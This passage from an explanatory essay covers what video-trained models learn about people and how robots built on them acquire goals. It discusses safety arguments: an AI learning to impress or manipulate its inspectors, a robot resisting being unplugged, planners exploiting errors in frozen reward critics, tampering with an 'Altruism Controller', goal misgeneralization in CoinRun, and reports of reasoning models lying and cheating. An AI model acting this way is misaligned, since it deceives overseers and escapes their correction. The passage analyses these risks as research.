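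| Model | Input | Original score | After training on judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Captions | 0.134 | |
| CLIP | Still frames | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| X3D-M | Video | 0.124 | |
| TimeSformer | Video | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| VideoMAE | Video | 0.087 | 0.124 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Video | 0.058 | 0.165 |

Garcia and Isik suggest that the best sentence encoder beat all 12 video encoders because judging a social scene requires abstract inferences about goals, roles and feelings, while video models mostly encode form and motion. A caption can distinguish friends boxing for fun from strangers fighting angrily, even though the punches look similar.

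However, MPNet was the best of 22 sentence encoders, and its lead over X3D-M is small for a test with only 50 clips. The median sentence encoder and the median video encoder both scored about 0.09. The captions also gave the sentence encoders a large advantage, because a person had already watched each clip and put its meaning into words. The result is good evidence that latent prediction on video isn't enough to make a model organise social scenes as people do, but weak evidence that a model trained on text would understand the same scenes better if it had to watch them.

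The further training changed less than 2% of each model's parameters. If people judged clips i and j alike and clip k the odd one out, the penalty was

max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2),

where d is the distance between two clips in the model's code. The penalty disappears once the matching pair is closer than the other pair by a margin of 0.2. A second penalty, applied six times in each pass through the data, pushed the whole pattern of distances towards the human one. V-JEPA 2.1's score nearly tripled. VideoMAE still fell short of the captions, and both VideoMAE and CLIP became slightly less accurate at picking the odd clip out.

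As a control, the researchers trained V-JEPA 2.1 in the same way to copy MPNet's similarities instead of people's. It reached only 0.123, so the human judgements had supplied information that the captions lacked. Training on the human judgements also made linear probes more accurate at predicting how positive, how energetic and how dominated by one person an interaction was, although the training had included no such labels. The probes became slightly less accurate at predicting whether the people were communicating. The model's attention spread from a single spot, such as one person's torso, to both people's faces, gazes and hands.

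The most surprising result came from animations of geometric shapes that help, hinder or ignore each other. A probe fitted to V-JEPA 2.1's representations classified these interactions as friendly, neutral or hostile with 55% accuracy before the further training and 81% after it, close to the level at which people agree with one another. The human judgements used in that training concerned only real people, so the model can't have learned about the shapes from them directly. Garcia and Isik conclude that video models already contain much of the relevant social information and that a little human data makes it usable. This conclusion fits the earlier suggestion that large models may differ less in what they represent than in how easily later training can use it. But three-second clips mostly test knowledge of movement, mood and perhaps aims, and they reveal very little about beliefs or values.

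### Completing a social scene

Researchers can test what a video generator has learned about people by describing a situation and leaving out the outcome, which the model then has to generate. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 15 classic psychology experiments into 135 such prompts. In one, a boy watches a woman repeatedly fail to reach a pen under a table, and a good video shows him helping her. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each video on five yes-or-no questions: whether the intended social behaviour appeared, whether the video followed the prompt, whether people's behaviour made sense, whether cues such as gaze were clear, and whether the video looked plausible.

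Sora 2 Pro averaged 79.6% and Veo 3.1 averaged 72.4%. The other six generators scored between 27.6% and 56.4%, and Wan 2.2 was the best of the open models at 48.3%. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 both scored 100% on showing concern for someone in distress. They scored lower on practical help, such as fetching the pen, at 62% and 49% respectively. Sora 2 Pro scored 84% on helping someone based on what that person could see, while Veo 3.1 scored 53%.

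These figures probably overstate social understanding. One generator was supposed to show a man following a woman's gaze to a drawer. It showed them chatting instead, but the video still earned a fifth of the marks for looking plausible. Ten people who rated 160 of the videos gave higher marks than Gemini for how the videos looked, but lower marks for whether the intended behaviour appeared and made sense.

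The prompts also came in easy versions, with more cues such as pointing and facial expressions, and hard versions, with fewer. Sora 2 Pro scored 74% on the easy versions and 79% on the hard ones. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a stronger ability to infer intentions from little information. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned what usually happens when a child cries near an adult, and generates that regardless of the cues. A false-belief test could help show which explanation is right, because a person with a false belief does something unusual, and the model has to keep track of the belief to generate that behavior. Peng and colleagues list two such tests but left them out of the main evaluation because the stories are too long for clips of 5 to 10 seconds. *MindWorldBench* (2026) instead gives a generator a person's mental state and tests whether the person then behaves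 accordingly.

All eight generators take written prompts and were trained on captioned video, so their social expectations may come as much from the captions as from the footage.

### Recognising aims and beliefs

Most other tests use language models that accept video, because researchers can ask them questions. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,039 multiple-choice questions about first-person recordings of everyday activities. The model receives the video up to a certain moment, then has to identify the camera wearer's goal, current belief or next action. For example, someone sewing might believe that the thread is too thick for the needle's eye.

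Most models identified the goal more than 80% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for people and 33% for guessing. On beliefs, the best models scored just over 50%, compared with 70% for people and 25% for guessing. On the next actions, they also scored just over 50%, compared with 77% for people. Only four people took the test, so the human figures are rough.

Some models received written narrations of the same events instead of the video. Large language models given a longer stretch of narration gave the best answers about beliefs and actions. But when models received only the last moment, a few frames were more useful than a few lines of text. For example, one narration left out that the wearer was already reaching for the scissors. So video has an advantage when the evidence is a movement the narration leaves out, while a written account may make a long task easier to follow.

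The belief questions are a limited test of whether a model can represent what someone believes. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer each "correct" belief from what the wearer did afterwards, and didn't ask the wearers what they had thought. The beliefs mostly concern objects and progress, such as whether a lawnmower has enough oil. People who have just checked the oil usually believe the truth about it, so a model can often answer correctly by keeping track of the lawnmower. It doesn't need to represent the wearer's belief separately from the facts, as it would for the diner with the wrong glass.

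Wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks the information, either. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to two open models answering the *EgoToM* questions. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones best in the middle layers and less well in later layers. When the researchers adjusted the parts of the models most sensitive to both this difference and the picture, the answers improved substantially. This suggests that the models had encoded more than they used. However, the researchers derived the adjustments from examples of right and wrong answers, so part of the improvement may come from information in those examples.

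Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SocialReasonBench*, tested somewhat newer models on harder questions. They took 532 clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose story branches according to the player's decisions. Because the game contains the other branches, the researchers could check what would have happened if a character had chosen differently. Each question has six options, so guessing scores about 17%. These are the results for three of the eight models, in per cent:

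| What the model has to identify | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character's intention | 93 | 84 | 85 | 73 |
| A character's next action | 88 | 67 | 74 | 59 |
| A character's emotion | 91 | 70 | 77 | 62 |
| A change in a relationship | 89 | 83 | 55 | 33 |
| The cause of an outcome | 86 | 71 | 56 | 38 |
| The result of a different choice | 88 | 62 | 50 | 36 |
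| The moral choice most players made | 86 | 67 | 29 | 29 |

The models again did better on questions about intentions than on questions about the consequences of other choices. In one scene, a police helicopter is agitating a character, and the negotiator talking to him or her can send it away. When asked what would happen if the negotiator refused to do so, GPT-4o chose an answer about the wind from the rotors. The right answer was about the character's growing distress. GPT-4o had apparently used general knowledge about helicopters rather than the character's reactions.

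Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-4o on relationships and causes suggests that newer models are improving, but the comparison isn't fair. Gemini 3 Pro received the full video with sound, GPT-4o received 32 silent frames, and Gemini models had helped to write the questions. Removing the sound lowered Gemini 3 Pro's overall score by about 6 points, with the largest drops on causes and emotions. Sound can matter because someone may make a threat with a friendly posture, so that only their words reveal it. More capable language models have come out since, so the remaining gap with humans may already be smaller.

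The moral questions come closest to testing knowledge of values, but there are only 21 of them. They also test whether a model can predict what most players of one game chose, and players may choose an option to see what happens. Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion about moral reasoning from these questions. None of these studies measures well whether a model knows what a particular person cares about.

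The most useful test for a household robot would be whether it notices its own social mistakes. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) presents about 400 videos of people talking to Jibo, a small tabletop robot. In one, the user walks out of the room and Jibo carries on with a face-recognition exercise. The researchers tested whether 18 language models, some of which also accept images or video, could recognise such errors, explain them and choose a better action. Some did well on individual tasks, but none did well on all eight, and people still did substantially better.

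All these question-answering models learned from text, so their scores can't show what video alone teaches about beliefs. A better test would adapt one that psychologists use with infants, who can't answer questions either. Suppose the diner puts down her glass and leaves the room, and a waiter then moves the glass behind a bottle. When she comes back, a model that represents her belief should have a larger prediction error if she reaches behind the bottle than if she reaches for the old spot. If she had watched the waiter move the glass, the pattern should reverse. A model that tracks only the glass would predict that she reaches behind the bottle in both cases. A model's failure would be hard to interpret, though, because current video models also have trouble keeping track of hidden objects.

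### Whether AI should model people at all

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give reasons to think that some of the gaps in these results make AI safer. They use "human models" to mean whatever a system learns about people's preferences, or about how people think and behave. They argue that researchers should put more effort into highly capable systems that don't need human models.

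One reason to test what a model knows about people is that this knowledge can make its work harder to check. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a city's transport network, and the design looks good to the people who inspect it. If the AI knows about transport but little about people, their approval is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. If it also has a detailed model of the people who will judge the design, it may have found what impresses them instead.

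An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of the designs a system could produce are good, and that all of these look good to inspectors. If 5% of the bad designs also look good by accident, then a design that passes inspection is good with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.045), or about 69%. If the system has learned what the inspectors look for and can make half of its bad designs look good, the probability falls to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%, even though the inspectors are just as careful.

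Another reason is that mistakes in building the system become more dangerous. A bug that reversed a system's objective would probably do more harm if the system were built around human preferences than if it were built to solve puzzles. A system that knows people well could also predict what its overseers will overlook, or how to persuade them. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They add a more speculative worry, that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

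They also acknowledge several objections. People want AI for human purposes, which are hard to specify to a system that knows nothing about people. Even the transport problem contains information about passengers. Systems that model people may also perform better, in which case developers will prefer them. These objections are very strong for the table-clearing robot, since its reward can reflect the diner's wishes only if its representation encodes them.

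Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised a different objection in a debate with Garrabrant that Rob Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. He argued that people can make a system safer by giving feedback on how it reasons as well as on its results, but that the system will learn about people from that feedback. Keeping it ignorant of people would mean giving up this oversight. Garrabrant replied that overseers might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but would find it far harder to tell honest reasoning about people from manipulation. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and doubted that a plan involving very little modelling of people could succeed. But they agreed on quite a lot, and Shah also favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, because the task largely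 determines how much a system has to learn about people.

Kumar and Garrabrant group video with text as sources from which an AI can learn to model people, and contrast both with computer-generated environments. The evidence on video suggests also separating silent footage from language. Silent footage of hands at work teaches a model how people move and some of what they are trying to do. A robot needs this knowledge to avoid grabbing a glass that someone is reaching for. Persuading or deceiving someone depends much more on knowing their beliefs and values, and speech and text reveal more about both. A developer could therefore pretrain a robot on silent footage and expect it to be less able to manipulate people than one trained on conversations. However, most current robot models also learn from text.

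Even without text, this protection might not last. In Garcia and Isik's experiment, about 24,000 odd-one-out judgements were enough to bring out social information that V-JEPA 2.1 had hardly seemed to contain. Ordinary training for work around people could have a similar effect, even if the developer didn't intend it.

A robot can also influence people without understanding them. Suppose it earns a point for every glass it clears, and diners tend to finish quickly and leave when it hovers beside them. Trial and error could teach it to hover, even if it represents nothing about embarrassment or impatience. A robot that did represent a diner's discomfort could pressure her more effectively, or it could back off, but only if its training had given it a reason to.

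## Finding where a video-trained agent gets its goals

A model that has only learned to predict video can't move a robot, because it doesn't output commands for one. Given a view of the dinner table, it might generate a plausible video of a waiter collecting the plates or of the diner picking up her glass, but nothing in its training favours bringing about one of these futures over the other. Developers have to add something that turns predictions into actions, and that addition largely determines which future the robot works toward. Four additions are common, and many robots combine two or more of them.

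### Copying what the video predicts

One option is to have the robot do whatever the model expects to happen. The video model supplies p(s′ | s, c), the probability of each next scene s′ given the present scene s and a command c. An inverse-dynamics model, q(a | s, s′), works out which action leads from one scene to the other. Together they make a policy:

π(a | s, c) = Σ (over next scenes s′) p(s′ | s, c) × q(a | s, s′).

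The robot company 1X controls its NEO robot this way. It trained a video generator on web video, then on first-person recordings of people, and finally on NEO's sensor data. The generator turns a written command into a video of the task. An inverse-dynamics model then finds the movements that would link the frames, and helps 1X reject videos that show movements the robot's body can't make.

A world-action model predicts both video and actions with a single network. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters and predicts the two together. Its success rate on RoboLab-120, 46.2%, was the highest of any world-action model on the leaderboard in November 2026. The user supplies camera images, the robot's state and a task, such as placing a mug upside down on a tray, and the model predicts the actions. Developers have not settled whether it is better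 to predict the scene before the action or generate both at once, and Yu and colleagues built OpenWAM partly to compare these approaches. One safety advantage of predicting the scene first is that a person or a program can inspect the expected outcome before the arm moves.

In this approach, the agent's goal comes from the recordings and the command, without a written reward. If people leave a diner's glass alone in 95 of 100 clips where she is still drinking, a model that predicts these clips perfectly, combined with a perfect inverse-dynamics model, gives a robot that leaves the glass 95% of the time, without being rewarded for this courtesy. If the robot is then given the command "clear the table", the model will predict what people do in clips with similar captions. If they take the glass in 40 of 100 such clips, the robot will take it 40% of the time.

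Developers also fine-tune these models on recordings of robots. If those recordings show only unoccupied tables, the model's prediction for an occupied table depends on how much the model retains from its earlier training. Runway reports that Praxis-1, after fine-tuning for a Google robot it had never encountered, succeeded in 80.0% of simulated trials, compared with 52.4% for the robot's original policy. This is good evidence that skill carries over from video, but the tasks didn't test whether manners learned from video carry over too.

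### Planning toward a picture

A robot can also search for actions that lead to a chosen result. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder by latent prediction on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, from which it learned how each movement of the arm changes the code of the scene. Neither stage used a reward. To set a task, a person supplies an image of the desired result, and the planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

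‖P(z, a₁, …, a_T) − g‖.

z is the code of the current camera image, P gives the code the model predicts after those actions, and g is the code of the goal image. The robot carries out the start of the plan, then makes a new plan from a new camera image. Using this method and a series of intermediate goals, robot arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in two laboratories where Assran and colleagues had collected no training data.

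Whoever chooses the goal image sets the planner's goal. Given a picture of an empty table, the planner would work toward it even if its million hours of training video included many considerate waiters. This looks like a clear case of video affecting only the predictions.

However, the planner measures distance in the learned code, so the code determines how much each difference from the goal image counts. Suppose the goal image shows a cleared table and a contented diner, and the robot must decide whether to take her unfinished wine. The scene will differ from the image by one glass if the robot leaves the wine, or by one annoyed expression if it takes it. If a glass adds 1 to the distance and an expression adds 0.2, taking the wine brings the scene closer to the goal. If further training raises the expression's contribution to 1.5, leaving the wine brings it closer, so the robot pursues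 a different outcome even though the goal image and the planner haven't changed.

The numbers are invented, but training can alter distances in this way. Garcia and Isik altered them for social scenes by fine-tuning V-JEPA 2 on odd-one-out judgements. So for this kind of agent, a change in representation can change the goal directly. The code can also include details the user never meant to specify. If the chair in the goal image is empty, the diner's presence adds to the distance, and the planner will favour actions it predicts will make her leave.

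### Practising inside the model

Reinforcement learning usually requires an agent to try things out, which is slow and sometimes dangerous for a robot. A good enough world model lets the agent practise on predicted scenes instead. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

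Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict video, and only a small part of that video needs to come with a record of the actions. Next, Hafner and colleagues add two small networks that read the world model's internal code and a label for the task. One learns to copy the actions in the recordings, and the other learns to predict the rewards. Both minimise

−Σ log p(recorded action) − Σ log p(recorded reward)

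over the next few steps. In the last phase, the copied policy acts inside the world model's imagined futures. The reward network scores what happens, and another small network estimates the rewards that lie beyond the imagined stretch. Training then minimises

Training makes actions that did better than expected more likely and actions that did worse less likely, while keeping the agent's policy, π, close to the copied policy. The loss is half the average log π of the actions that did worse, minus half the average log π of the actions that did better, plus 0.3 × KL(π, copied policy).

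The first two terms make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The last term measures how far the policy π has moved from the copied policy and penalizes that distance.

The goal therefore has two sources, the reward labels and the behaviour of the people in the recordings. How strongly do those people hold the agent back? Consider a single decision about whether to take a drinker's glass, and suppose that the recorded people took it 1% of the time but that the reward network scores taking it as better. If p is the agent's probability of taking the glass, the reward terms push p upward with a force of

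0.5 / (p(1 − p)),

which is never less than 2. The last term pulls it back with a force of

0.3 × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(0.01/0.99)],

which is only about 1.4 when p is one half. The pull is weaker than the push at every value of p, so p keeps rising toward 1. If people took the glass only once in 1,000 times, the rise would stop, but at about 45%. A real agent makes many decisions with the same network and trains for a limited time, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that copied manners would restrain this agent much less than the word "copied" implies.

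Dreamer 4 keeps its predictions unusually separate from its goals. The part of the network that handles the task receives information from the world model but sends none back. Hafner and colleagues did this so that only the agent's actions, not its current task, would influence the predicted future. In the standard version of the last training phase, the world model also stays frozen while the policy changes. A robot built this way couldn't come to predict that diners enjoy losing their glasses just because that prediction would increase its reward. But the reward network still depends on the video-trained representation, so it can score only what that representation contains.

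Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, had no human recordings to copy. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it learned from scratch and found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. The researchers tested which training signals its representation depended on and found that predicting observations mattered more than reward. So even when an agent's goal comes entirely from reward, most of its representation may come from prediction.

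### Taking instructions from a language model

Recent general-purpose robots often contain a language model as well. In the simplest arrangement, the language model reads a command c, looks at the scene s and chooses a smaller task g, and a separate policy carries it out:

π(a | s, c) = Σ (over smaller tasks g) p(g | s, c) × π(a | s, g).

If a person asks for the table to be cleared, the language model might write "collect the plates, but leave the wine because she is still drinking". The decision to leave the wine would come from text, where people often explain when it is rude to take something. The policy that carries out the instruction needs only the skill to pick up plates.

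Many robots connect the two parts more tightly, with the language model passing on an internal code instead of a written step. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a vision-language module interprets the scene and the instruction, and a second module produces the movements. The developers trained both together on robot recordings, human videos and synthetic data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a 2026 system, similarly joins a pretrained vision-language model to a network that generates actions. Hugging Face's *VLA-JEPA* describes a robot policy that uses V-JEPA 2 for a video-prediction task during training only. When the robot is running, its commands go through a Qwen language model. Video can therefore shape the representations of a robot that receives its tasks through language.

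With these tighter connections, the language model's good sense still may not affect what the arm does. The language model on its own might explain why the diner should keep her glass. But if the action module learned only from demonstrations of people clearing unattended tables, it may never have learned to respond to the part of the code that represents drinking. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* uses the term "grounding gap" for the shortfall between what a model has learned about language and what it can reliably do. NVIDIA is discussing practical skills, but the gap could equally affect a robot's manners.

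### Why watching people may supply no motive

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on "brain-like AI", argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that text is a special case because training a language model to predict text turns observed behaviour directly into the model's own behaviour. If the next letter in a document is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context. The distribution p(next token | text so far) is both its prediction and its policy, so it imitates people without any desire to do so.

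Byrnes thinks this imitation accounts for nearly all of what current language models can do. He illustrates this with partly invented odds that a model will produce a difficult proof, which rise from 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training to 0.1% after pretraining on text, 1% after training on feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. The model also picks up human-like desires and habits, because they underlie the behaviour it copies. Byrnes considers this the main reason that today's language models are mostly nice.

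He argues that brains work differently. A person watching someone else predicts sights and sounds but acts by sending commands to muscles, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. People do imitate each other, but only when they want to. Someone who sees a friend they admire take up skateboarding may try it too, but seeing someone they despise do it makes them less inclined to.

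Byrnes imagines an observer who sees a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queueing gets it and that nobody minds. These facts give no reason to queue to an observer who doesn't already like ice cream. Most people would also feel some urge to fit in, or some sympathy if Ahmed looked sad, but Byrnes attributes those reactions to innate social drives, which an AI lacks unless someone builds them in. Better knowledge of other minds doesn't supply those drives, since a hunter can think about what an animal wants without sympathizing with it.

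The argument means that a world model can predict in detail how much the diner will mind losing her wine without giving the table-clearing robot any reason to care. That knowledge belongs in p, while any motive has to come from r. If the robot earns points for collecting glasses, it could even use the prediction to choose a moment when she is looking away.

Byrnes goes further and concludes that powerful future AI trained mainly by reinforcement learning will by default treat people as obstacles or resources. Besides the point about Ahmed, this conclusion requires that developers fail to write rewards that make the agent care about people's welfare for its own sake, and that the agent plan well enough for this failure to be dangerous. Byrnes defends both claims, but someone could reject either and still agree that an agent can learn to predict people without learning to care about them.

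### An AI raised on a household video feed

Byrnes had defended a similar view in an exchange with Scott Viteri, an alignment researcher. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri imagines an AI with a loving family and playmates, trained in a way that resembles a human childhood in every relevant respect. He argues that training data and procedure would matter more to the result than hardware or architecture. He says that competent minds tend to settle on the same concepts, and that values are made of concepts, since even an AI that wanted only paperclips would need a concept of a paperclip.

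Byrnes replied that a household isn't training data until someone specifies how to turn events into a training signal. Raising a rock in a loving family doesn't produce a child, and neither would raising a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a board and then plays itself for ten years.

Viteri suggested the usual objective of predicting what comes next. Byrnes then imagined replacing the child with a video camera and training a model to predict its recordings. When the mother says "How are…" and presses a button to let the AI respond, the AI completes her sentence with "…you doing, my sweet child?" because it has learned to predict her speech rather than to answer as a child would. Similarly, the AI would learn to predict when other people say "I'm hungry", but it would never say so when it was hungry itself. If the developers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would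 soon learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict the video.

The example shows what a passive recording leaves out, but its conclusion depends on what was recorded. Suppose the data came from a robot's own cameras while a person controlled it remotely, and included its battery level and every trip to the charger. A low battery would be a very good predictor of what happens next, so a model trained to predict these recordings would use the battery level, and a policy trained to imitate them would recharge when the battery was low. The policy would have acquired something that functions like hunger from prediction alone, because the recordings linked battery level to the robot's own actions.

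Viteri proposed a system that stores its observations, internal state and actions separately and keeps training on its observations. He expected it to choose actions that make its surroundings more predictable. Byrnes replied with a counterexample. Suppose 99.9% of training sequences continue an "A" with "B" and random characters, and 0.1% continue it with an endless row of "C"s. An ordinary predictor given "A" will choose "B", although "C" would make the rest far easier to predict. Viteri agreed about ordinary predictors but said his design was different. He also sketched a version in which language models exchange messages and benefit from being honest with one another. Byrnes objected that those models would already have learned human behaviour from internet text.

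Viteri and Byrnes disagree partly about words, since Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture and Byrnes counts much of it as the AI's nature. They disagree less about the narrower question of what prediction alone produces. Neither gives a worked example of an AI that acquires a child's motives just by watching a family, without copying a child's actions or receiving motives from a programmer.

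### Where copying comes back

The argument about observation and behaviour applies to the four additions in different degrees:

| Addition | What sets the goal | What watching people can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics or a world-action model | Recordings and a command | A tendency to do what people do |
| Planning toward a picture | The picture | How much each difference from it counts |
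| Reinforcement learning inside the model | Reward labels | A copied starting point, if the recordings include actions |
| A language model | An instruction and the model's reading of it | Mostly skill, because the habits come from text |

World-action models are the clearest exception. As Byrnes points out, a predicted image isn't a motor command, but an inverse-dynamics model can translate one into the other. Once 1X adds such a model, a robot can watch people leave a glass alone, predict that the glass will stay where it is, and therefore leave it there. As with models trained on text, the robot doesn't need a separate wish to imitate people, and its developers don't need to reward considerate behaviour.

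However, the copying is less direct from video than from text. In a video of a restaurant, the model has to predict the waiter, the diner and everyone in the background, and something has to determine whose part the robot plays. First-person recordings help because the predicted hands appear where the robot's own hands would be, and a command helps too. Without either, the model could accurately predict what the diner will do next without producing a good plan for the robot.

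Latent actions are learned codes that stand in for missing action labels. If the codes accurately describe the actions, agents could learn by copying unlabelled footage too.

Language-led robots, in which a language model writes out the next task, are an exception for another reason. The language model has already learned its behaviour from text about people, so Byrnes's account of why chatbots are mostly nice should apply to the plans it writes. Even if a company replaced every text-trained part of the movement system with a video-trained one, the robot's aims could still come largely from text. Researchers comparing two such robots should therefore use the same language model in both, or remove it from both.

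The argument still holds for an agent that uses video only to predict and gets its goal from elsewhere. Dreamer 3 fits this description, and so does V-JEPA 2's planner, except that its learned encoding affects how it measures distance to the goal. Dreamer 4 starts by copying people's behaviour, but its last training phase can override those habits wherever the reward favours something else.

Byrnes makes the same prediction about language models. He thinks that training on human feedback mostly selects among behaviours learned from text, while heavier reinforcement learning selects for success by any means and gradually displaces the good habits. He cites user reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors, which are suggestive but weak evidence. The same concern applies to robot companies such as Embo that plan to finish training with reinforcement learning.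 If he is right, how much of the diner's protection survives depends less on the amount of video than on how long and intensively developers train on reward afterwards.

### A cost the agent cannot change

LeCun wants to settle the goal in the design. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that plans with a learned world model and tries to keep a number called its cost as low as possible. The cost of a plan is roughly

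Σ (over imagined steps) IC(s) + critic(last imagined state).

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, a measure of immediate discomfort that training can't alter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* says this cost would penalise damage to the agent and breaking built-in rules, for example. LeCun suggests it also include drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. The critic is a trainable network that estimates future intrinsic cost.

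LeCun has since called this approach "objective-driven AI". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* reports that he considers submission to humans and empathy the two essential guardrails. He would also add many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives one of his examples, that a robot shouldn't swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

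LeCun and Byrnes agree that an agent needs a goal from somewhere other than its world model, but they disagree about whether imitating people makes a model safe. In a comment quoted by the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun calls language models unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Byrnes sees that emulation as the main reason they are safe.

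In his reply to LeCun's proposal, Byrnes first argues that a robot's drives could set it against people. A robot that wants to avoid hunger has a reason to stop people from unplugging its charger, and a curious robot has a reason to escape dull work. Kindness would have to outweigh these drives, but LeCun's paper has only a few phrases about how to build kindness into a robot.

Byrnes fills in the details so that he can examine a specific design. People might watch recordings from the robot and rate each frame for how happy or distressed the humans nearby are. The developers would train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it, and make its score part of the intrinsic cost. He then raises two objections about how this system would generalise.

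One problem is that the frozen network has to score scenes quite unlike those that people rated, and the agent has an incentive to find scenes that the network scores wrongly. Byrnes imagines an AI that likes watching films of happy people because they score highly. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain strange textures score higher than any real person's happiness. He also describes an AI that keeps people strapped to beds and on heroin, constantly thanking it. Freezing the network prevents the agent from rewriting its score but doesn't correct the network's mistakes.

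The other objection is that the same critic becomes less safe when the planner is more capable. The critic has to estimate the eventual cost of plans that nobody has tried. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets an excellent score from the critic. A planner that considers 100 plans has about a 1% chance of encountering such a plan. One that considers 100,000 will almost certainly encounter one, and will choose it because it scores better than the harmless alternatives.

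Both objections depend on the agent being able to search widely. They apply much more strongly to the powerful systems LeCun hopes to build than to a robot that can only move plates, which has few ways to exploit an error. Byrnes also acknowledges that he is criticising his own reconstruction of the proposal.

One reader pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost would probably take the world model's representation as input, not the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the cost generalise better, but people would have to label representations that they can't interpret. The representation would also keep changing as the world model learned, so the agent's goal could change even though the intrinsic cost stayed fixed. In the dinner example, a number that once represented the diner's distress might come to represent something else, and the cost would then penalise the wrong thing.

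Another reader proposed training the score on a model that had already learned human body language from video. This is a sensible use of video, and Garcia and Isik's results suggest it would need relatively few human labels. Byrnes accepted that such pretraining is good practice but doesn't think it addresses the hard part. A better score contains fewer mistakes, but the agent would still search for those that remain.

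The most detailed reply is *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, named after the layered world model in LeCun's design. It proposes an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from social drives and how much comes from other drives, such as saving power. If social drives contributed unusually little to a plan for the day, the controller would make the agent reconsider it. The reply also suggests checking whether plans meet human standards of reasoning in science, ethics and other disciplines, but notes that people disagree about those standards.

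Byrnes answered that even if only one person's standards counted, he wouldn't know what code to write. His original objections also seem to apply to the controller. If it is a learned network, a planner could find plans that it misclassifies as altruistic. Even according to the reply, the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it.

LeCun has compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets, which engineers improved by repeated testing and refinement. The comparison works well for his rule about the knife, because a sensor can measure how close the arm is to a person, engineers can test the rule thousands of times, and a failure shows them what to fix. A rule about whether a diner has finished her wine has to rely on a learned judgement, because no sensor measures that, and engineers can test the rule only in the situations they think to stage.

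## Predicting which goal an agent learns from ambiguous training

Engineers can't train the table-clearing robot on every kind of dinner, so even a correct reward may fit more than one goal. To predict which goal the robot will learn, researchers need to know what else influences the outcome. One influence might be the concepts the robot already has, which training on video could change.

### A coin at the end of the level

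The best-known experiment on this problem uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

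The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) replicated the experiment. The original agent in this replication scored about the same when the coin was invisible, so it had probably been picking up coins only by accident. Training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent go for coins wherever they were.

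Langosco and colleagues also examined what goal the agents had learned instead of reaching the coin. Each agent had a policy and a critic, which estimated future reward, and both used the same network to process the image. The critic gave much higher values to scenes at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

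In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line lay in its way, even though the training reward had not favoured colour over shape.

### Shields without monsters

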